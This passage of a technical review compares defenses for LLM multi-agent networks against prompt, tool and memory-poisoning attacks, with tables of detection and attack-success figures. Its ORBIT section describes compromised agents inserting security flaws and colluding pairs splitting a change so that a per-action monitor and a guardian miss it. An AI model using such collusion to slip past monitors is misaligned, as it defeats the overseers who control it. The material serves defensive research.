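Here c is the covariance between the two scores across agents. If the token scores rank the agents in roughly the opposite order to the reply scores, c is negative and the token scores count in reverse. This makes a large difference for tool attacks in a tree, where the AUC was 99.56% with this formula, 90.67% without token scores, and 48.27% with a plain average.

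Pan and colleagues train the detector without artificial noise, by teaching it to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to tell that theme apart from one taken from another conversation.

They compared the two detectors on the same six tests as before, again with eight agents and three attackers. These are averages over the four topologies:

| Attack | AUC, BlindGuard | AUC, XG-Guard | ASR, BlindGuard | ASR, XG-Guard |
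|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 77.9% | 89.7% | 24.3% | 22.5% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 83.2% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Prompt, math | 66.6% | 97.8% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Tool | 85.8% | 99.2% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 81.3% | 99.2% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| Memory, commonsense | 74.3% | 93.8% | 14.4% | 2.1% |

XG-Guard's AUC was below 90% in two of the 24 tests (87.11% and 89.78%), although Pan and colleagues write that it was above 90% in all of them. Still, XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard's performance without using any labeled attacks. Pan and colleagues didn't test it on larger networks.

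The token scores also explain the result, because each token's distance from the theme, multiplied by c, measures its contribution. In two published examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which would help a person checking an alarm. It sometimes highlighted punctuation too, because a comma's embedding also reflects the words around it. Pan and colleagues didn't measure how often the highlighted words are the right ones.

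### When no single agent stands out

Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested both detectors while presenting a competing one, FGLGuard, which learns from automatically labeled conversations. Two of their tests used planted attackers. The other three had none, and the detectors had to recognize records of unsafe behavior, such as agents carrying out a harmful request or following instructions hidden in a tool's output. The table gives AUC, with G-Safeguard retrained on labeled data from each test:

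| Test | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, commonsense memory attack | 78.8% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| Planted, PoisonRAG | 59.2% | 39.6% | 92.2% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 45.6% | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| R-Judge | 27.8% | 78.8% | 81.0% |
| AgentDojo | 58.4% | 36.6% | 67.6% |

The results in the first row are close to those in the original papers. In the second, XG-Guard fell from about 99% to 39.6%, which Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute to running the agents on a newer model, GPT-5 mini. On the last three tests, BlindGuard never did much better than guessing, and XG-Guard did well only on R-Judge. The researchers say this is because agents in an unsafe conversation tend to drift together, so none of them looks unusual. This is the speed-of-sound problem again, except that there is no attacker to catch in the first round.

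### The detection budget

In their main tests, BlindGuard and XG-Guard each flagged exactly three agents, and three agents were compromised. For every attacker a detector missed, it had to flag one honest agent, so false positives equaled false negatives and precision equaled the share of attackers caught.

The published AUCs seem to come from these flags and not from the full ranking. If a detector catches m of the three attackers, it also flags 3 − m of the five honest agents. The AUC of such a yes-or-no result is:

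½ × [1 + m/3 − (3 − m)/5] = (8m + 6)/30

This is 100% for three attackers caught, 73.3% for two, 46.7% for one and 20% for none. Each of BlindGuard's results in the main tests is consistent with an average of these four values over 60 questions. In the transfer test, BlindGuard would then have caught between 67% and 73% of the attackers, and G-Safeguard between 49% and 55%. Picking three agents at random would catch 37.5% on average.

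A real operator doesn't know how many agents are attackers. If the rule ran unchanged on a clean network of eight, it would cut off three honest agents, a false positive rate of 37.5%. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard without attackers, and the system's accuracy stayed within two points of its accuracy without the defense, which was 90% or 100%. They don't report how many honest agents lost their links. Losing three agents hardly matters when all eight answer the same easy question, but it could stop the work if each agent had a separate part of a project.

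Allowing too few flags also does harm. When Miao and colleagues allowed only two flags against three attackers, G-Safeguard's average ASR was 25.0%, up from 18.5% in what appears to be the same MMLU test with three flags. They also tried flagging every agent above a fixed anomaly score, which removes the need to know the number of attackers. ASR was similar in most tests, but for memory attacks it rose from 8.67% to 15.00% in the random network and from 9.33% to 15.67% in the star network. Again, they don't say how many honest agents this version flagged.

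A fixed threshold may not carry over to new tasks either. Yu, Jiang and colleagues set BlindGuard's threshold to block at most 5% of harmless conversations, but it blocked 12% to 30%. Accuracy fell by up to 10.7 points.

For larger networks, Miao and colleagues report only ASR, under the PoisonRAG memory attack:

| Agents | Defense | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 15.89% | 23.22% | 29.51% |
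| 20 | BlindGuard | 3.51% | 4.54% | 5.57% |
| 50 | None | 5.67% | 16.31% | 20.92% |
| 50 | BlindGuard | 1.81% | 2.66% | 3.76% |

BlindGuard cut the round-3 attack success rate by more than 80% in networks of both 20 and 50 agents. The number of compromised agents was almost certainly three at both sizes. Miao and colleagues say that exactly three are compromised "in all test scenarios", and the percentages support this, since they fit 17 honest agents answering 57 questions in the 20-agent network and 47 honest agents answering 60 in the 50-agent network.

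The share of compromised agents therefore fell from 37.5% in the network of eight to 15% and then 6%. This makes detection easier, because a few attackers among many similar honest agents have little effect on the averages. It also guarantees a low false positive rate however bad the detector is, since three flags can wrongly mark at most 3 of the 47 honest agents, or 6.4%. If a fifth of the 50 agents were compromised, three flags would miss at least seven of the ten attackers.

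### When honest agents do different jobs

In most of these tests, all agents answer the same question, so honest replies tend to look alike. Large networks usually divide up the work. Suppose a network has 90 coders and 10 lawyers, and honest agents have a similarity of 0.9 within a role and 0.2 across roles. A new agent, controlled by an attacker, has a similarity of 0.6 to the coders and 0.2 to the lawyers. The average similarities to the 100 honest agents are:

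- coder: (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2)/100 = 0.83
- attacker: (90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2)/100 = 0.56
- lawyer: (90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.9)/100 = 0.27

BlindGuard's rule would flag three lawyers. It would have to flag eleven agents to catch the attacker, and ten of them would be false alarms. The AUC is still 90%, because the attacker looks more suspicious than 90 of the 100 honest agents. XG-Guard has a similar weakness, since the coders would dominate its theme.

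One objection is that 0.2 is the similarity between coders and lawyers before training. BlindGuard's contrastive loss gives both roles the same "honest" label, so it pushes their descriptions together. If the other numbers stay the same, the lawyers look less odd than the attacker once training raises this similarity above about 0.52.

This works only if the training conversations contain both roles in the same networks, and if training doesn't also group the attacker with them. The second condition is uncertain because BlindGuard learns to separate normal behavior from random noise, and a fluent malicious message may look more like an unfamiliar honest role than like noise. If the company later adds accountants, the detector will not have learned to treat them as normal.

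Even honest agents with the same job can differ too much for BlindGuard to classify them correctly. In an example from Miao and colleagues, agents answer a question about the chance that a student will have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged honest agents that used an unusual format or made extra assumptions, and missed attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats.

There is little direct evidence on mixed roles. Ma and colleagues tested BlindGuard on a workflow with an observer, a clue solver, an item manager and a planner, and its AUC was 41.5%, against 49.4% for random scores. But the task was to detect the agents' own mistakes, not attacks, so the mixture of roles may not explain the low score. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) reports a somewhat better result in a recommendation system where some agents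 represent users and others represent items. The researchers replaced BlindGuard's encoder because the two kinds of agent have very different numbers of links, and the modified version moderately reduced the harm to user agents in most settings.

If the operator knows each agent's role, a simpler fix is to compare each agent only with others in the same role. An attacker posing as a coder would then average 0.6 while honest coders average 0.9, and no lawyer would look odd. But this can't help with a role that only one agent has, such as the coordinator at the center of a star network.

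## SAIGuard, INFA-Guard and PropGuard: defenses that model how a message spreads

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard cut an agent's outgoing links only after it writes something suspicious. By then the agent may have leaked private data, and others may be repeating its claim. The cut also removes any useful work the agent was doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that an operator could instead filter a flagged agent's messages or warn users. Three designs from 2026 go further. SAIGuard checks messages before delivery, INFA-Guard treats infected agents differently from attackers, and PropGuard traces a harmful claim to its source and reruns the conversation from there.

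### SAIGuard: checking a message before delivery

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a message would affect the network before any agent reads it. A pilot test motivated this approach. When a tool attack hit one of six agents, no agent's state moved more than 3.00% from normal, but the combined state of the network moved by 51.78%. The size of that gap depends on how the researchers combined the states, which their formula doesn't specify. If they averaged them, the combined state could move by 52% only if the agents' normal states nearly cancelled each other out, which is unlikely for agents working on the same task.

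SAIGuard starts with hᵢ, an embedding of agent i's role, memory, tools and past interactions. It attaches the embedding of the new message to the agent that is about to receive it, and zeros to every other agent:

xᵢ = [hᵢ, mᵢ], where mᵢ is the message's embedding for the recipient and 0 for all others

A GNN then passes these numbers along the network's links. Each layer represents one round of communication, and Shi and colleagues use two. In the speed-of-sound example, a message from A to B would change the simulated states of B, D and G before B reads it. The system also pools all the agents' states into one state for the whole network.

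Next, a decoder tries to reproduce each simulated state. Shi and colleagues train it only on runs without an attack, so it should reproduce familiar states well and strange ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, where x̂ᵢ is the decoder's version of the simulated state xᵢ:

eᵢ = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The threshold comes from the errors in clean runs:

τ = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD, which a few extreme values barely affect, is the median distance between the clean errors and their median. Shi and colleagues set k to 3. If the median error is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, the threshold is 1.44.

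The term "simulation" overstates what this step does. SAIGuard can't predict whether B would believe A's claim, because training compares the GNN's output only with the decoder's copy of it, not with what the agents went on to write. It can only measure whether the claim looks unfamiliar once the GNN has mixed it with the states of nearby agents. Much of the detection also works without the simulation. On the PoisonRAG memory attack, removing it lowered the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful messages caught) only from 98.68% to 95.95%.

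SAIGuard handles a flagged message according to its source. It blocks a malicious message from outside the network, and in the tests it replaced malicious prompts with harmless ones. If an attacker altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. Asking for a rewrite only helps if the sender is honest, because an agent would produce another bad message if an attacker controlled its underlying model.

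The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances. ASR here is the share of test questions on which the attack succeeded, averaged over chain, tree, star and random topologies:

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, math | 19.26% | 9.38% | 12.50% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Tool | 54.06% | 18.09% | 28.10% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
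| Memory, PoisonRAG | 51.16% | 39.65% | 39.77% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages | 13.99% | 2.32% | 0.78% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Average | 34.62% | 17.36% | 20.29% | 16.51% | 5.37% |

SAIGuard's average of 5.37% is about a third of the 16.51% for XG-Guard, the next best. But four-fifths of that gap comes from the memory attack. On the other three attacks, SAIGuard averages 6.0% and XG-Guard 9.0%.

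The way Shi and colleagues measure accuracy also favors SAIGuard. They count a question as correct if at least half of all the agents get it right, and SAIGuard scored 89.83% against XG-Guard's 80.13%. Replacing a malicious prompt turns an attacker back into an honest agent, while cutting its links leaves it giving the wrong answer. With three attackers among eight agents, at least four of the five honest agents have to be right. If each honest agent independently has an 80% chance of being right, that happens 74% of the time. With all eight agents honest, at least four are right 99% of the time. Restoring an agent is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that SAIGuard is better at detecting attacks.

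Shi and colleagues also ran networks of 20, 50 and 80 agents in chains, trees and stars. They report that SAIGuard had the lowest ASR at every size and in every topology, while XG-Guard's results were unstable. This is encouraging, but ASR doesn't measure how many harmless messages SAIGuard blocked or rewrote. They also don't say whether they set new thresholds for the larger networks.

### What happens to SAIGuard's alarm rule in a larger network

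SAIGuard's first stage raises an alarm if the error for the whole network passes its threshold, or if any single agent's error does. More agents mean more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the errors in clean runs follow a normal distribution. With k = 3, the threshold is then three standard deviations above the mean, and an honest agent passes it 0.135% of the time. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N agents is:

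P(alarm) = 1 − (1 − 0.00135)ᴺ

| Agents | Chance of a false alarm per check |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 2.7% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

The real chance per agent could be higher than 0.135%, because reconstruction errors are squared distances, which can't be negative but are sometimes very large. If they followed an exponential distribution, honest agents would exceed the threshold set by the same formula 5.9% of the time, and even a network of eight would raise a false alarm in 38% of checks. Shi and colleagues' own results suggest a rate between these two. On PoisonRAG, 98.36% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.01% of the harmful ones. If three messages in eight were harmful, it flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, again assuming independence, a network of 80 honest agents would raise a false alarm in 55% of checks.

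Assuming independence, on the other hand, probably makes the estimated chance of a false alarm too high. Agents discussing the same odd question may all look strange at once, and the GNN mixes the states of neighbors, so their errors tend to rise together. If all the errors are identical, the chance of an alarm stays at 0.135% however large the network is. If 80 agents instead form eight groups of ten, with identical errors within each group, the chance is 1.1%, the same as for eight independent agents, but each alarm involves at least ten agents. The average number of honest agents over the threshold is 0.108 per check with or without correlation, so correlated errors cause fewer false alarms, but each involves more agents on average.

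The effect of an alarm depends on what SAIGuard does next. If it checks one message at a time, it decides whether to block each message based on the alarm alone. In a network of 80 agents, it would then block about 10% of harmless messages, many because of an agent unrelated to the message.

In practice, SAIGuard checks all incoming messages together. After an alarm, it compares each recipient's own error with the agent threshold and intervenes only where the error is higher. Under the 0.135% assumption, a clean network of 1,000 agents still raises an alarm in 74% of checks, but SAIGuard intervenes on an average of 1.35 messages per check. With this second step, the share of harmless messages it disturbs no longer grows with the network. The alarm rate would still matter if a person had to review every alarm.

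Because of this second step, SAIGuard raises an alarm and then lets every message through if the error for the whole network passes its threshold but no single agent's does. The pilot test pointed to this situation, in which each agent changes a little and the network changes a lot. The step can also pick the wrong message, because the GNN spreads a malicious message's influence to agents up to two links away, which in a star network means every agent, and their errors may rise too.

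An operator could set new thresholds for a larger network. If errors are still assumed to be normal and independent, keeping false alarms at 1.1% per check would require raising k from 3 to about 3.6 for 80 agents and 4.25 for 1,000. Shi and colleagues found that detection was stable for k between 2 and 4, and that higher values missed more attacks. Estimating such rare events also takes a lot of clean data, because at k = 4.25 an honest agent exceeds the threshold only about once in 90,000 checks.

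A more practical method would be to run the larger network without an attacker, record the highest agent error in each check, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those maximums exceed it. This accounts for correlation between agents' errors. It also corrects for any change in the errors themselves, which could matter more than the number of agents. If honest agents' errors rose by one standard deviation because each agent now had more neighbors, the old threshold would be only two standard deviations above the new mean. A clean network of 80 independent agents would then raise an alarm in 84% of checks.

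### INFA-Guard: treating attackers and infected agents differently

SAIGuard tries to stop a false claim from entering the network. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that have already accepted one. An agent counts as infected if no attacker controls it and it switches from a right answer to a wrong one. To show why these agents matter, the researchers let attackers spread a claim for one round and then defended against the attackers only. By round 3, ASR was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when they also dealt with the infected agents. This is the problem from the speed-of-sound example, where cutting A's links after round 1 leaves B to spread the claim.

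Their detector is a GNN like G-Safeguard's, but it also takes into account how each agent changes, using the agent's latest reply, the difference from its previous reply, and the average of all its replies. It gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. Training therefore requires labels for both, so the shortage of labeled attacks is a bigger problem than it is for G-Safeguard.

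Zhou and colleagues also use the fact that an infection has to come from somewhere. During training, they penalize the detector for calling an agent infected when none of its neighbors looks suspicious:

penalty = P(infected) × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

Here, a is the highest attacker probability among the agent's neighbors, and b is their highest infection probability. If an agent has an 80% chance of being infected and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbor instead has a 90% chance of being an attacker, the penalty falls to 0.006.

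In use, INFA-Guard applies a similar rule. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbor, the system clears it only if the agent is more than two links from any known attacker and its infection probability isn't rising. Otherwise, the system flags the most suspicious of the agent's neighbors. An honest agent that reaches a wrong answer on its own could therefore get an innocent neighbor flagged.

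The rule also becomes less useful as agents gain links. In a complete graph, every agent is next to the attacker, so having an attacker as a neighbor doesn't help identify who is infected. In a random network of 80 agents with a density of 0.2, each agent has about sixteen senders. If 10% of agents are attackers, about 81% of agents have at least one attacker among their senders, compared with 27% if each agent has only three senders.

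INFA-Guard keeps the network's links and replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be one, including its model, role, memory and tools. For an infected agent, a language model rewrites the reply to remove the harmful content, which adds little to the total token use. Both repairs suit agents that all answer the same question. In a network of coders and lawyers, INFA-Guard might replace a compromised lawyer with another coder, leaving no agent to do the legal work. It also copies the same agent every time, so after it replaces three attackers in a network of eight, that agent and its copies hold half the votes.

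The main tests used random networks of GPT-4o-mini agents. ASR here is the share of agents behaving wrongly or maliciously after three rounds:

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt, math | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

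INFA-Guard did much better than G-Safeguard on tool and memory attacks, but part of this gain may come from how it rewrites infected replies. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the agents use, rewrites these replies and is instructed to give the correct answer. The test therefore partly compares a network that has help from a stronger model with one that doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues then ran the detector on larger networks without retraining it:

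| Agents | Defense | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 15.1% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| 20 | INFA-Guard | 9.0% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 | None | 13.3% | 15.0% | 17.3% |
| 50 | INFA-Guard | 10.2% | 9.6% | 9.2% |

INFA-Guard reduced ASR in round 3 from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. The benefit was smaller with 50 agents, though there was also less harm to prevent. Zhou and colleagues describe the fall from 10.2% to 9.2% over three rounds in the 50-agent network as "self-healing". That is a drop of half an agent on average, which is weak evidence of recovery but better evidence that the attack had stopped spreading.

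About 9% of agents were still wrong at both sizes. These could be attackers that INFA-Guard missed or honest agents that answered hard questions incorrectly, and which of the two they are matters a lot for whether the defense scales. The scaling test also has no results for G-Safeguard, so it can't show whether separating attackers from infected agents helps more in a larger network.

### PropGuard: finding the source and replaying the conversation

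Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, draw a graph with a separate node for each agent in each round. Eight agents over three rounds give 24 nodes. Edges connect each agent to itself in the next round, and each sender to the agents that use its message. This makes it possible to follow a claim backward in time, in four steps:

1. A GNN reads the agents' replies and gives each node a risk score. The three riskiest nodes become starting points.
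2. An inspector, a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B), explores outward from each starting point. It can read the messages, memory and tool outputs of nearby nodes. At each step it adds one node to the suspicious set or stops.
3. GPT-4o-mini then judges which of these nodes are harmful. The harmful nodes that no earlier harmful node leads to are the sources.
4. PropGuard repairs the sources, for instance by cleaning a poisoned memory or generating a new reply. It then reruns every later step that the sources could have influenced.

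Yan and colleagues train the inspector by reinforcement learning on simulated attacks where they know the true path. It receives a reward for matching the truly harmful nodes and a small penalty for each node it adds, so exploring everything isn't the best strategy.

In one published example, three of eight agents argued for a wrong definition of a logical fallacy. The other five began with the right answer, but by the last round all eight were wrong. The inspector started from the three attackers' first messages and added only one more node. PropGuard repaired the three sources, and after the replay all eight agents were right. It had to rerun all sixteen later nodes because the attackers' first messages had reached every other agent.

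In a second, harder example, three agents had false memories stating that light fixtures are not fixed assets. The risk scores were misleading, and all three starting points were honest agents. The inspector still found every attacker, but by then its suspicious set contained 20 of the 24 nodes. PropGuard also misidentified one honest agent as a source, which did little harm because the agent only had to write its answer again. If G-Safeguard had made the same mistake, the network would have lost that agent's messages.

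Yan and colleagues compared the defenses on GPT-4o-mini agents after three rounds. These are average ASRs over the four topologies, again as a share of agents:

| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, commonsense | 50.8% | 26.5% | 27.1% | 18.3% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 45.6% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 12.8% |
| Prompt, math | 25.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% | 8.0% |
| Tool | 45.5% | 22.3% | 19.1% | 7.7% |
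| Memory, PoisonRAG | 36.1% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 6.3% |

PropGuard had the lowest average ASR for every attack, although its inspector was trained only on random networks. INFA-Guard's lead over G-Safeguard nearly disappeared in these tests, except on memory attacks. On tool attacks in random networks, INFA-Guard's ASR was 17.7%, compared with 2.1% in Zhou and colleagues' own test. Yan and colleagues say they followed INFA-Guard's setup, so the difference suggests that the results are sensitive to implementation details. PropGuard's results may be too, and no other group has tested it yet.

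Most of PropGuard's advantage seems to come from reading agents' messages, memories and tool outputs. When Yan and colleagues let it read only the replies, ASR in random networks rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks. When they had it cut links instead of repairing and replaying, ASR rose only to 10.3% and 11.3%. PropGuard will probably work less well for an operator who can't inspect other people's agents this closely.

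In the main tests, PropGuard's replay also began only after the agents had finished all three rounds. That works for a question with one final answer, but rerunning a conversation can't recall a sent email or recover leaked data. SAIGuard suits those cases better because it acts before a message is delivered.

Yan and colleagues varied the number of agents in random networks answering commonsense questions, and report that PropGuard's performance remained stable. It may still struggle in large networks under heavier attack. By default, it searches from three starting points, and the inspector can add only a limited number of nodes from each. If 16 of 80 agents were compromised, those three searches would have to find all 16. If the inspector erred as badly as in the light-fixture example, its suspicious set would grow to 200 of the 240 nodes, each with its own messages and memory to read.

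### TopoSHIELD and STAR

The TopoSHIELD detector scores how risky each agent is and how easily an attack could travel along each link. It then cuts the riskiest links and isolates whole groups of agents it considers compromised. This could contain an attack that has already infected a group, but it also cuts off the group's honest members. Huang and colleagues report 58% less toxicity with GPT-4o and a task success rate above 90%. They also say TopoSHIELD scales better than earlier defenses, but neither figure measures how it performs as agents are added.

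STAR checks what each agent says and ignores the network's structure. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a defense against attackers that work together. In the paper's attack, each compromised agent reads its allies' latest replies, then supports their argument if it is strong or adds a new one if it is weak. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of questions on which the final vote picks the attackers' answer. Without a defense, cooperation raised the average ASR from 61.42% to 67.19%.

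After each round, a language model marks every sentence of each reply as true or false, gives its confidence, and corrects the false ones. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for the sentences marked false. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the agent's reply and leaves the agent out of the final vote. In a published example, one sentence marked false with a confidence of only 0.40 was enough to flag the agent.

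This rule has the same weakness as SAIGuard's alarm, except that false alarms add up over sentences instead of agents. If the checker rejects 2% of true sentences with a confidence above 0.3, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of honest ten-sentence replies.

The main test used five agents, two of them compromised, over three rounds. The larger one used seven agents, three of them compromised, over four rounds. Averaged over three language models and three sets of questions, these are the shares of final answers that were correct under the cooperative attack:

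| Defense | Five agents | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| STAR | 69.6% | 69.7% |

STAR held up well against a larger share of attackers, but the test added only two agents, which is too few to show how it scales. A better reason for optimism is that STAR judges each reply separately and never uses the pattern of links, so its accuracy on a given reply should be about the same in a network of 700 agents as in one of seven.

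STAR depends on the checker's ability to find the right answer. On logic questions with GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, STAR got 41.00% right in the five-agent test under cooperative attack, while G-Safeguard got 52.00%. Each defense could flag at most three agents per round in these tests, and a network with more attackers would need a higher limit.

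## Guardian agents: what the ORBIT experiments found

A guardian agent doesn't need to be trained on example conversations, as the graph detectors do, because it is a general language model with written instructions about what to look for. It can also block one bad action without cutting off the agent that attempted it. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a guardian agent on agents that write software together.

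ORBIT is an open-source framework for testing attacks and defenses on agent networks. It runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. A researcher can change the network, task, attack or defense while keeping the rest fixed. Hagag and colleagues could therefore test the same defense on the same tasks against a lone attacker and a colluding pair.

### A monitor without memory and a guardian with one

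Both designs use GPT-5 Nano to judge the actions of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. This setup is common in AI control research, where a weaker but trusted model oversees a more capable one that may be working against its users.

The monitor has no memory. Whenever an agent writes a message or calls a tool, GPT-5 Nano receives that one item, the agent's name and a list of warning signs. It returns a suspicion score s between 0 and 1 with a short reason, and the system blocks the action if:

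s ≥ τ, where τ is 0.5 by default

A blocked tool call doesn't run, and the system tells the agent that it blocked the action. A blocked message disappears from the conversation.

The guardian scores and blocks in the same way, but it keeps a log for each agent i, with the turn t in which the agent produced each message m:

Hᵢ = [(t₁, m₁), (t₂, m₂), …]

The guardian, GPT-5 Nano, rereads the agent's whole log for every new message or tool call, so each check takes more compute than the last. New messages go into the log even if the guardian blocks them, so an earlier attempt can raise suspicion about a later one.

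In the speed-of-sound example, the monitor would read B's claim that sound travels faster in air without seeing that B had just answered "water". The guardian would detect the change because both answers are in B's log. But it wouldn't see that B had read A's message in between, because that message is in A's log.

### One compromised agent, then a colluding pair

In the main test, several agents fixed real bugs in the same copy of an open-source program. The published results are consistent with 50 tasks of four bugs each. In one version of the attack, a single compromised agent fixed its bug and also tried to insert a security flaw. In the other, two agents each made part of a change, and only the two parts together created the flaw.

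Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 50 runs in which the attack succeeded. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and it agreed with a human grader on 91 of 100 samples. The last column shows the share of bugs the agents fixed when there was no attack.

| Defense | ASR, one compromised agent | ASR, colluding pair | Bugs fixed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
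| Warning in the agents' instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

(In the dual-LLM defense, a second model without tools summarizes everything that an agent's tools return, so the agent never reads the raw text.)

Against one compromised agent, the monitor and the guardian each cut successful attacks from 36 to 6. Neither reduced the success rate of collusion attacks, which stayed at 30% with the monitor and rose to 34% with the guardian. The same proportional reduction as in the single-agent case would have lowered it to 5%.

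With 50 runs, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's effect on collusion ranges from a 14-point reduction to a 14-point increase, so the monitor may have helped a little. The difference between its effects on the two attacks is much clearer, at 60 points with an interval of 40 to 80.

Without the monitor, the colluding pair succeeded less often than the lone attacker, perhaps because both agents had to do their part. With the monitor running, the pair succeeded more than twice as often as the lone attacker. An operator who tested the monitor only against single compromised agents would greatly overestimate the system's safety.

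This finding comes from one kind of collusion, one task and one model. Hagag and colleagues also tested whether a coalition of agents could get better results for itself when a team divided up software tasks. The coalitions gained no measurable advantage even without a defense, so there was nothing for a monitor to prevent.

Both designs worked against harmful requests from users. In a star network of Qwen3-235B agents using a web browser, ASR fell from 36% to 10% with the monitor and 9% with the guardian. When users asked GPT-4o agents to write malware, ASR fell from 11.2% to zero with either one.

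### Why neither design stopped the colluding pair

The monitor scores each action separately, but the harm came from two actions combined. If a colluding agent makes an edit that an honest programmer might also make, the monitor has no basis for scoring it differently from the honest edit, and a lower threshold would block both. The run records fit this explanation, since the monitor intervened repeatedly when one agent was compromised but found almost nothing to block when two colluded.

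The guardian's memory doesn't solve the problem, because each log covers only one agent. When the guardian judges the second agent's edit, the first agent's edit is in a different log. To connect the two edits, the guardian would have to read the logs together, and the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of agents.

The judge's instructions may also have contributed. The warning signs that Hagag and colleagues publish for the judge cover prompt injection and compromised agents, but include nothing specific to collusion. Better instructions might help a guardian that could see both agents, but would probably do little for a judge that sees only one harmless-looking edit.

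Memory made no measurable difference against a lone attacker either. The monitor and the guardian both ended at 12%, probably because an edit that inserts a flaw looks suspicious on its own. A log might be more useful in longer jobs, where an attacker's behavior could change gradually.

Watching the whole group at once may not be enough to catch collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied groups of three to eight agents with monitors that read the internal activity of every agent's model. A version trained on agents' own decisions to collude or refuse caught only 45% of collusion attempts when allowed false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations. Reading only the agents' public messages worked far less well.

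Collusion is also hard to distinguish from ordinary teamwork. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that aggressive monitoring could penalize useful coordination. In a software project, two agents often make edits that only work together, so a guardian that treated every such pair as suspicious would hinder normal work.

### False alarms and the blocking threshold

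On tasks without an attack, the monitor wrongly blocked 27 actions across 14 of 50 runs (28%). The agents usually recovered by trying another approach, and every run finished. The share of bugs they fixed was 3.5 percentage points lower than without the monitor, with a confidence interval from 9 points lower to 2 points higher.

Hagag and colleagues then repeated the tests with higher thresholds:

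| Threshold τ | Monitor: ASR | Monitor: wrong blocks | Guardian: ASR | Guardian: wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

Raising the monitor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts wrong blocks from 27 to three and keeps 70% of the security gain. The attack success rate is 72% without a defense, 12% at a threshold of 0.5, and 30% at 0.9, so the reduction shrinks from 60 points to 42. The ORBIT paper, however, states that a higher threshold removes the false positives but gives up most of the security gain. A threshold of 0.8 looks like a reasonable compromise, since it allows four more successful attacks in 50 than 0.5 does but avoids 17 of the 27 wrong blocks.

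A wrong block in ORBIT does little harm because the agent loses only one step and can try again. Rejecting a whole conversation does more harm because its answer is lost. Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested a language-model judge that accepted or rejected whole conversations, and it blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless ones, depending on the task. On programming questions it blocked 51%, and accuracy fell by 24.4 points.

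Agents may not always recover, even when they can retry. In the browser tests with Qwen3-235B, the agents completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks without a defense, 44 with the monitor and 43 with the guardian. The difference could be due to chance, but it is larger than in the coding tests.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a guardian review flagged calls before blocking them. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a first check compares each tool call with a plan for the task, and the guardian reviews only the calls that this check flags. The guardian reviewed about a quarter of harmless calls and cleared 23 of the 73 that the first check had flagged by mistake. This review and a rule that lets read-only calls through together reduced the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 32.9% to 19.7%, which is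 still high. The review didn't change the success rate of harmful steps.

### Small teams and fixed attacks

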